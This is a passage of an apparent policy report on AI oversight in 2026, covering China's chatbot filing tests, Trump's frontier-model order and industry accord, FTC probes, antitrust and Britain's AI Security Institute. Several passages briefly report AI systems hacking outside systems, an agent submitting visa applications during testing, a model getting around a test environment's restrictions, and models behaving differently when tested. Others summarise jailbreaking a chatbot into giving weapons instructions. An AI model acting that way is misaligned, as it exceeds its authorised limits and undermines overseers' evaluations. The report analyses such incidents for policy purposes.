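The first two groups have the most weight because each of their 17 risks needs at least 50 test questions, while the other 14 risks need only 20 each. That makes 1,130 compulsory questions, of which 450 (40%) concern discrimination and 400 (35%) concern "socialist core values". The latter group includes pornography and the promotion of terrorism, as well as three clearly political risks, which are subversion of the state, harm to national security or the country's image, and separatism. Those three account for 150 questions, or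 13% of the total. The questions the chatbot must not refuse include some about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so it cannot simply avoid politics.

The list of 31 risks does not mention weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or loss of control. A tester could count instructions for a nerve agent as a danger to national security, but the standard does not require any test questions about nerve agents. The pass mark would also be far too low for such questions. Insults in one answer out of ten would do limited harm, but a single correct recipe for a nerve agent could kill thousands of people.

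The tests also measure what a model writes rather than what it can do. They give it no tools and nothing to break into, so an agent able to break out of its test environment could pass easily. The standard does require some ordinary security work, such as searching the model for hidden backdoors and watching for malicious inputs, but this mainly protects the model from attackers. The standard covers only services to the public, so it would not apply to an accident during a company's internal tests, like the one at OpenAI.

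### What officials say about losing control

Official documents give more weight to the risk of AI escaping human control than the filing tests do. In September 2024, a safety framework written under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China said that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

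*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the newer *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The framework warns that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and recommends keeping such material out of training data. It also recommends "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. It mentions that criminals could train malicious versions of models whose weights anyone can download, but calls for little more than better assessment of this risk.

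The framework is not binding, but it may lead to binding rules, since Chinese regulators often turn such guidance into technical standards, and much faster than American regulators do. Four months after the first version, the standards committee behind it published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after Framework 2.0, the committee invited organizations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. But the standard used for filing dates from April 2025, five months before Framework 2.0, and has no tests to match the framework.

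In May 2026 the CAC, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), issued joint guidelines on AI agents. The guidelines say that developers should get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, and that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. In a bilingual interview published by Sinocism, a newsletter on China, a CAC official listed "behavioral loss-of-control" among the risks. These are policy guidelines and do not set a test that a model must pass before release. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) presents them as a way to promote agents as much as to control them.

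Xi said in July that AI should "always remain under human control". In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that American models such as Mythos could threaten China's critical infrastructure, and called for a system to control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Such statements may be more than diplomacy. Sheehan and Singer note that the CAC released Framework 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations a week later, which suggests it was meant mainly for Chinese officials and developers. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) adds that Chinese policymakers mostly see AI as powerful but governable.

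China has no general AI law. Its cabinet, the State Council, planned to submit one in 2023 and again in 2024, then dropped it from the plan for 2025. In July 2026 an NDRC spokesman promised to speed up work on the law, according to ITHome's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). On 3 November another NDRC official repeated the promise and added that safety standards would cover the whole life cycle of AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Neither official gave a date. If the standards cover training and internal testing, they would close the biggest gap in the filing system.

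The courts are only a partial substitute. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that under an opinion of the Supreme People's Court, someone harmed by generative AI software must show that the provider was at fault. The more autonomous the software is, the higher the provider's duty of care.

### Who shapes the rules

China has no competitive elections, and citizens cannot campaign freely for or against a rule. Officials answer to their superiors in the Communist Party, who worry most about political stability. According to Sheehan and Singer, China has made binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content. An official who approves a chatbot that insults the party faces immediate embarrassment, but can more easily leave the risk of a catastrophe to a successor.

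The party also wants economic growth, and Chinese developers already face American limits on chip sales. Sheehan and Singer judged that the party gave more weight to development than to risk, in both its statements and its practice.

Ministries have their own interests. The CAC's power rests on its control of the internet, and the industry ministry's on its ties with manufacturers and technology firms. In August 2025 the industry ministry published draft rules on AI ethics that are separate from the CAC's filing (translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, 2026). A general AI law would have to settle who is in charge, which may be one reason it is taking so long. The extent of the ministries' rivalry is hard to judge because they rarely argue in public, and they did issue the agent guidelines together.

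Local governments want AI companies to settle in their cities. Beijing's officials offer applicants one-on-one guidance, which helped cut the average filing time to two months, and the city government advertises in *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) that the city has 30% of the country's filed models. Beijing's government therefore has an interest in approving the services that its own internet office reviews. Researchers disagree about whether economic growth also helps officials' careers. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found in 2005 that provincial leaders were more likely to be promoted if their provinces' economies grew faster, but Victor Shih and colleagues found in 2012 that growth had not helped officials reach a higher rank in the party.

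Companies have influence mainly because they help write the rules. The filing standard names 41 organizations as drafters, and more than half are companies, including Baidu, DeepSeek and the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei. As Stigler's theory would predict, these companies helped write a standard that they must meet. They also know how models work, which most officials do not. Outside comments can change a rule too. The CAC's April 2023 draft of the interim measures required generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. After companies and scholars objected, the final version required only effective measures to improve accuracy, and it expressly exempted organizations that do not serve the public.

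Scientists have done more to put extreme risks on the agenda. Leading laboratories and universities helped with Framework 2.0, and in February 2025 Chinese experts set up an association that describes itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote on the CAC's website that the framework should protect humanity's long-term survival, China Daily reports. In October 2026 scholars at Zhejiang University published their own proposal for an AI law. But scientists have to persuade officials, because they cannot appeal to voters.

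### Would the same system work for dangerous models?

Supporters of licensing can point out that the filing requirement has not stopped China's AI industry. Companies completed 497 national filings in the first ten months of 2026, about 50 a month, and DeepSeek and Moonshot both released models with around a trillion parameters in the first half of the year. China also has the legal and administrative system that America lacks, with a register, reviewers in every province and the power to hold back a service. A first step toward testing for weapons knowledge or dangerous autonomy could be to revise the national standard.

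The objection is that these reviews are quick because they are easy. Anyone who knows the rules can read a chatbot's answer about the Communist Party and decide within seconds whether it passes. Skilled people may need weeks to find out whether a model can break into a power company, and a capable model may behave differently if it detects the test. China also reviews services, so many of the 1,245 are far from the frontier. Reviewing a service before it opens in China does little about published weights, which anyone abroad can download. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a test environment's restrictions at Britain's AI Security Institute, so Chinese models have some of the abilities that the filing tests don't cover.

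Filing does not even keep out all the products it was designed to screen. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, the CAC took action against more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). That is over six times the number of services and applications on the CAC's lists, although some of their providers may have filed properly and broken other rules.

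China's experience is therefore good evidence that requiring approval before release need not cripple an AI industry, but it does little to show that officials can recognize a dangerous model. A government that wanted to control frontier risks would need far fewer reviews than China conducts, since only a handful of companies train frontier models, but each review would take much more time and expertise. Sheehan and Singer found in 2025 that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind that of the United States, which had no compulsory review.

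## The White House: voluntary testing, an accord with six companies and existing powers

Unlike China, the United States does not require a review of new AI models, but in 2026 President Trump set up a voluntary one without waiting for Congress. A president can give orders to federal officials, ask companies for promises, and have agencies use powers that Congress has already granted. He cannot impose a new duty on private companies unless an existing statute allows it. This is why Executive Order 14409, Trump's main order on frontier models, sets many deadlines for agencies but none for developers.

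### What Order 14409 set up

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the order's drafters were worried about the hacking abilities of models such as Anthropic's Mythos. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is therefore mostly about hacking. It gave agencies 30 days to start improving the defences of government computers and to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. It also required officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defensive tools, including frontier models in some cases.

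For frontier models, officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to build a voluntary framework and a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can hack. Officials choose a level of ability, and a model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials.

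Under the framework, a company that is still developing a model can ask whether the model will count as covered. If it will, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together. Early access is meant to let the partners secure critical infrastructure before criminals have a similar tool. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public may wait longer, though the order doesn't require the company to delay public release.

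A compute threshold can miss a cheap model that hacks well and include an expensive one that hacks badly. Measuring hacking ability directly avoids this problem, but it misses a model that could help a terrorist design a biological virus, unless that model is also good at hacking. Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for companies to train a model to pass, but also harder for outsiders to tell whether the tests are any good.

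The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits what officials can do under the order, but it does not bind Congress.

The framework was still confidential in September. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other groups asked Trump to publish it. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but warned that a framework shared only with the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. The signatories included both free-market groups, such as the R Street Institute, and Public Citizen, which usually wants more regulation.

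### The signing that Trump called off

Trump had planned to sign the order on 21 May. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), he rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI czar, raised concerns. Mitchell adds that other technology leaders reportedly called the president. Trump said only that he did not like "certain aspects" of the order.

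Earlier drafts called for 90 days of access instead of 30, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Industry representatives argued that this would slow product releases, as EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports. Their concern was reasonable. OpenAI released the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, so a 90-day wait would have required it to hand over Astra in June, before the full GPT-5.6 was out. But a month gives testers little time with a model whose abilities nobody fully knows yet.

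The phone calls may not have caused the cut. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) notes that the signed text is nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May, the day after the cancelled signing. Officials may have shortened the period before that draft leaked, in which case the calls delayed the order by 12 days and changed little else. Or the period's length may have been one of the few things that changed afterwards.

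Either way, the episode fits Olson's account of small groups with a lot at stake. If the reports are right, a few people stopped a presidential order by telephone, while 28 organizations had to write an open letter to ask what was in the framework. After Trump signed the order, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it, according to Fortune (2026).

### The accord of 29 September

The July break-ins showed that a model could do damage before it was released, a risk the order's framework did not address. In response, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

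Mark Zuckerberg of Meta drafted the accord, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reports by Semafor and Politico. The idea came out of a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped to gather support. Meta had refused to sign the EU's code of practice the year before, but it evidently did not object to written promises as such. The EU's code helps a regulator enforce a law, whereas the accord has no penalties and Meta could write it itself.

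Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four commitments:

- Internal controls must monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team must check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
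- An independent outside auditor or evaluator must assess the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors must oversee all this and receive the auditors' reports.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were at the White House lunch where the others agreed to it. No European or Chinese company signed it, so it does not cover Mistral, DeepSeek or Moonshot.

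*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) points out that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". The accord's text leaves open the possibility of turning the commitments into law later.

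### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to oversee the government's work on AI. On the day of the accord, he had ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. The vice chairs are Emil Michael of the defence department, Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

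*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force's first action concerned an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during testing. The Force's leaders then warned AI companies that they would not accept late reports, weak fixes or "a failure to take responsibility". According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Michael will build a system for companies to give the government early warning of hacks, breaches and similar problems. If companies use it, officials could learn of a case like the Hugging Face break-in, which fell outside California's reporting rule.

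The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until 12 February 2027 to work out how the government should handle AI. The Force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cyberattacks and critical infrastructure, biological and dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability". It did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the Force and the six companies agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives them from a White House statement:

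| What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan, with dates, for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying | 31 January 2027 |

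The companies would therefore have auditors a year before the compulsory audits in Illinois begin. But each company only has to hire its auditor by the end of December. It has no deadline for finishing the audit, and the board meeting is only an aim. The published commitments also let each company decide what its auditor may see. OpenAI restricted its outside investigators to 18 days of activity after the break-in, and a company could still meet the deadline by hiring an auditor that had agreed to similar limits.

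If a company misses a deadline, it pays no fine and no agency can order it to catch up. It would annoy the president and face awkward questions from journalists. That may be enough to get a company to do something easy, like forming a team, but it is less likely to make one fix a serious problem found by an auditor if the fix would delay a profitable model.

### Do companies need permission to release a model?

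Some reporters think releases already depend on government approval. Hashim and colleagues at Transformer write that the MONITOR Act, which would require approval by law, would in effect formalize current practice. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* calls the developers "voluntold", meaning they were told to volunteer.

Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the framework gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. Suppose that on 1 March a developer finishes a model that can break into banks. It gives the NSA access, and on 20 March officials ask it to delay the release until summer. The company could still release the model on 31 March without violating the order.

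Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, expect no penalties for developers that stay out of the framework, but think they may find it harder to win government contracts or get early access to federal cybersecurity resources. For a developer with large defence contracts, the risk of losing future government work could be a stronger threat than California's maximum fine of one million dollars.

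The government also has tougher tools. In 2026 it made Anthropic block non-US citizens from using its most advanced models, and an export control directive forced the company to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5. American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. Such a restriction makes it hard to run a chatbot with users worldwide. The order's clause against licensing does not prevent these restrictions, because it only limits what officials can do under the order's section on frontier models.

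Companies probably don't need approval for most models, but releasing one with exceptional hacking ability against the NSA's wishes would likely be reckless. It is hard to know how often officials have asked for a delay, or whether any company has refused, while the framework is secret. Companies also delay models on their own initiative. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September over safety concerns, which Rugaber and colleagues describe as the company's own decision.

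Informal approval has some of the drawbacks of licensing without its safeguards. Under a licensing law, a company could read the standard, get a written decision and challenge it in court. A company that gets a request by phone can do none of these things, and voters cannot tell whether officials were too strict or too lenient. Informal approval does let officials raise a concern about a new danger on the day they discover it.

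### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The FTC, which protects consumers and enforces competition law, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began in the summer. The agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the investigation could be costly and might force it to change how it designs its models.

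A subpoena is compulsory, unlike anything in the accord. The FTC gets this power from a law that bans unfair or deceptive business practices and does not mention AI. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

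Deception is probably easier to prove than unfairness. On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If OpenAI was reassuring its customers about the same dangers at the time, the FTC may have a case. An unfairness claim fits less well because the main victim was another company that was not using OpenAI's product when the agents broke in.

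The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind. Instead, it gets an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek large penalties if the company violates it. In 2012 Facebook accepted a privacy order that required an independent assessment every two years, and in 2019 it agreed to pay five billion dollars for violating that order. An FTC order against an AI developer could similarly require it to get outside safety audits, without a new law. This route can be slow, as seven years passed between Facebook's order and its penalty.

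The same law may give the accord a little legal force. A company that publicly promises to hire an auditor, advertises its models as audited and never hires one could be deceiving its customers. Ferguson, who helped set the deadline as a vice chair of the Force, could pursue such a case as chairman of the FTC. But the FTC would have to show that the broken promise mattered to customers. That could be difficult, because few people choose a chatbot based on its developer's board committees.

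Ferguson's two roles also raise a concern about fairness. Congress designed the FTC to be independent of the president, but Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and its chairman now helps run a presidential task force. Basu calls Amodei a "bogeyman" for Trump's supporters, so people may suspect the FTC is punishing Anthropic for its politics. That is hard to rule out, but the FTC also subpoenaed OpenAI, and both companies had disclosed serious incidents.

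### When competitors agree to slow down

Competition law, however, can punish companies for being cautious together. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If two developers agreed to delay their next models by six months, their customers would be left with worse products in the meantime. A company can legally decide on such a delay alone. Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI was pacing its progress and sometimes chose not to train a model. Those decisions need no exemption from competition law, provided OpenAI had not arranged them with its rivals.

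An agreement would keep careful companies from losing customers to less careful ones, but antitrust law forbids such agreements, and safety is a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding among engineers, who had argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

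On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports their claim that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The case looks weak if public statements are the only evidence, because *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) requires plaintiffs to offer facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behaviour. But losing would be expensive, since winning plaintiffs receive three times their losses. If 10 million subscribers had each lost 10 dollars to an illegal delay, the companies would owe 300 million dollars.

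Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. They may both be right, because the law is stricter about some kinds of cooperation than others. Companies can usually share methods for testing models or agree on technical standards, as long as they do not use this cooperation to fix prices or release dates. The regular meetings on safety standards planned in the accord are therefore probably legal, but a joint pause is much riskier legally.

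The White House also probably could not grant a full waiver by itself. The Justice Department can promise not to prosecute, but this would not stop customers or state attorneys general from suing. The Defense Production Act of 1950 might help. It allows the government to approve voluntary agreements among competitors for national defence, and protects companies that follow them from antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let suppliers of medical equipment coordinate during the pandemic. Trump could try the same for AI safety, though he would have to show a threat to national defence. He also said on the day of the accord that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI.

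Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies legally allowed to discuss how to slow down dangerous research could also use those talks to keep prices high or shut out a new rival. Guidance would settle the easy cases, such as sharing incident reports, but a joint pause would remain about as legally risky as before unless Congress passed an exemption or made the pause compulsory.

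### The promises of 2023

The accord follows a similar agreement from July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House. Nine others, including Nvidia, joined later. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. Of the six companies in the 2026 accord, only Musk's had not signed the 2023 commitments.

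*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang and colleagues, assesses how well the 16 companies had kept these promises. It breaks each commitment into specific actions and checks for public evidence of each one. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero.

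These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. Companies have decent reasons not to publish the details of their security, so a zero does not prove that a company left its weights unprotected. But outsiders rely mostly on disclosure to judge whether a company has kept a voluntary commitment, and if they can't tell, the company can break it without even harming its reputation.

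Melissa Heikkilä had reached a similar view in *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024), an article in MIT Technology Review. Companies were testing their models more and had worked on ways to label AI-generated content, but they had made little progress on transparency or accountability. The improvements were mostly in things the companies had commercial reasons to do anyway.

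At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, agreed to publish safety frameworks and to be open about how they applied them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report on it until some weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking its word. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and no authority could decide who was right.

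Other industries have tried self-regulation for longer. American chemical companies started a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox found that its members had reduced their pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside it. They suspected that some had joined to hide behind the programme's good name, which was possible because it then had no outside checks and no penalties for poor performance.

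The 2026 accord improves on these early programmes by calling for an outside auditor and, since December, by including dates. It still has no penalties, and neither the accord nor the December commitments require companies to publish what the auditors find.

### Fast to start and easy to end

Speed is the best argument for acting through the White House. Trump signed Order 14409 less than two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. The accord came 70 days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and its first deadlines fall before the end of the year. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. Officials can also adapt the voluntary system quickly. The NSA can change its benchmark when models improve, whereas a compute threshold in a statute may stay the same for years.

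Levi and colleagues think the voluntary framework could also become a foundation for stronger federal oversight. If Congress later made the system binding, the companies would already have auditors, and officials would know more about which tests work.

But promises can also take the place of a law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett modelled this for pollution in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), where companies clean up just enough that citizens no longer find it worthwhile to fight for a law. This can leave everyone better off, because citizens get cleaner air and save the cost of a campaign. It works less well if citizens cannot see what the companies have done, as with AI safety. Johnson, who helped to inspire the accord, can also keep AI bills from reaching a vote in the House.

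The other weakness is that a president can undo earlier presidential actions. Biden's October 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government, which was stricter than anything Trump has ordered. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. PPC Land (2026) describes Order 14409 as bringing back, in voluntary form, the safety review that Trump had abolished.

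Companies have trouble planning around rules that change this often, and it may be rational for them to do the minimum until the next election. They can also leave the accord. Trump's successor will take office in January 2029 and could revoke Order 14409 the same day, or keep the order and let the accord lapse by no longer asking the companies about it.

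## The British and American AI institutes: hiring experts into government

Voluntary tests and compulsory rules both need people in government who can judge technical claims. If a developer reports that its model refused 99% of 1,000 requests for help with weapons, an official cannot judge that figure without knowing how hard the testers tried to get the model to comply. A less skilled official might record a refusal as a pass when further testing would have overcome it. In May 2026, four experts at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax, and it refused. They then sent it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them step-by-step instructions, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

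People with these skills can earn many times more at an AI company than in government. Britain has probably done the most to hire them anyway. The British AISI had roughly 100 employees in May, more than twice as many as the EU's evaluation unit had in July.

### An institute that no law created

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, how fast their models were improving. Sunak set up a Frontier AI Taskforce and turned it into a permanent institute that November, at the AI safety summit he hosted at Bletchley Park. He told the New York Times that companies couldn't be left to check their own work.

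Parliament never passed a law to create AISI, which began as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI has no power of its own to demand a model, fine a company or delay a release. It also has little protection from politicians, because a prime minister can reorganize a department without a vote. Andy Burnham did this in July 2026, within days of taking office, when he merged the science department with the business department (Civil Service World, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS*, 2026), though AISI survived.

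In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) to reflect a focus on crime and national security, according to ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025). Some people feared that it would stop studying loss of control. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told Parliament that the risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, and AISI has kept working on both.

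The British government has committed a total of £360 million, or about $480 million, to AISI, while the institute's American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. Even if the British money had to last eight years, it would come to $60 million a year, six times the American budget.

### Hiring without open competition

British law normally requires the civil service to hire people on merit, through fair and open competition. AI companies often take about a week from application to first day. In 2024 AISI took the problem of competing with that speed under civil service rules to the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the solution.

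The law lets the commission exempt an appointment from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. The commission tried out "Class Approvals", which let AISI hire a small number of people for one type of role without seeking approval for each hire. In return, every candidate had to pass several technical and behavioural interviews, and AISI had to report on how it used the exemption. The commission was satisfied, raised the limit on hires and later offered the same arrangement to other organizations.

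Open competition exists partly to stop officials from giving jobs to their friends. This is a danger in AI safety because the field is small and many people in it know each other. The interviews and reports reduce the danger, but the commission publishes individual exemptions only for senior posts, so outsiders cannot check most exemptions for other posts.

### Ten attempts at a simulated break-in

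AISI published one of its best-known evaluations in April 2026, six days after Anthropic announced Mythos. The testers had built a simulated company network and divided a complete takeover of it into 32 steps, starting with finding out what was on the network. They estimated that a skilled human would need 20 hours to finish. Mythos completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts, which no earlier model had done in any attempt. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

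With only three successes in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network also had no defenders watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the test did not show that Mythos could take over a well-protected company. But it was strong evidence that the model could carry out a long attack by itself, which mattered more to ministers than the exact rate.

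In another study, the AI Security Institute compared the hacking abilities of closed models with those of open models, whose weights anyone can download. Two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This gap is roughly how long a government has, after a dangerous closed model appears, to fix its computers before criminals can download something similar.

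Developers have changed their products because of AISI's work. In September 2025 OpenAI said AISI's testers had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI responded to some of them by changing the software or the way it enforced its rules. In 2026 the testers broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got hacking tips from it. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said companies try to fix such problems and then report back.

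Most of this evidence comes from AISI and the developers, and both have an interest in showing that their cooperation works. AISI has also found major gaps in every leading model it has tested. This suggests the fixes help against particular attacks but have not made any model secure.

### The model that AISI did not get

Companies give AISI their models voluntarily, usually before release. Under this arrangement, AISI was the only body outside the United States with early access to Mythos in April 2026, according to *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026). The EU's AI Office was still trying to get access months later.

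Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that in early September Anthropic left AISI out of its pre-release testing for the first time, withholding its next model, Mythos 5.1. OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra the week before.

The explanation, which emerged on 24 September, was that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British testers until American officials had examined them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an official who said this was "because they're American companies". The aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

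Britain got its access back on 12 October. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had lobbied for this and said he was very confident that AISI could test the latest models. But he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) consider AISI highly effective but think its reliance on companies' goodwill threatens the whole arrangement. The September episode suggests that AISI's position is even weaker, because Anthropic's goodwill would not have been enough if the White House had kept objecting.

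A law could make pre-release testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. But if the US government told Anthropic to withhold a model and the British government told it to hand the model over, the company would probably obey the US government and delay its British launch. British businesses would then lack a tool their American competitors could use. A legal power would be more useful against a company that did not want to cooperate, because it would lose its British customers if it refused.

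Even when companies cooperate with AISI, they do not tell its researchers how they train their top models, so the researchers mainly study how a finished model behaves. This makes hidden flaws harder to find, especially if the model behaves differently when it detects a test, a problem AISI is also studying.

### The American centre and its three names

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, at about the same time as Britain set up its institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the new version "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Lutnick wanted it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological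 and chemical weapons, to evaluate foreign models, and to resist foreign regulation of American technology.

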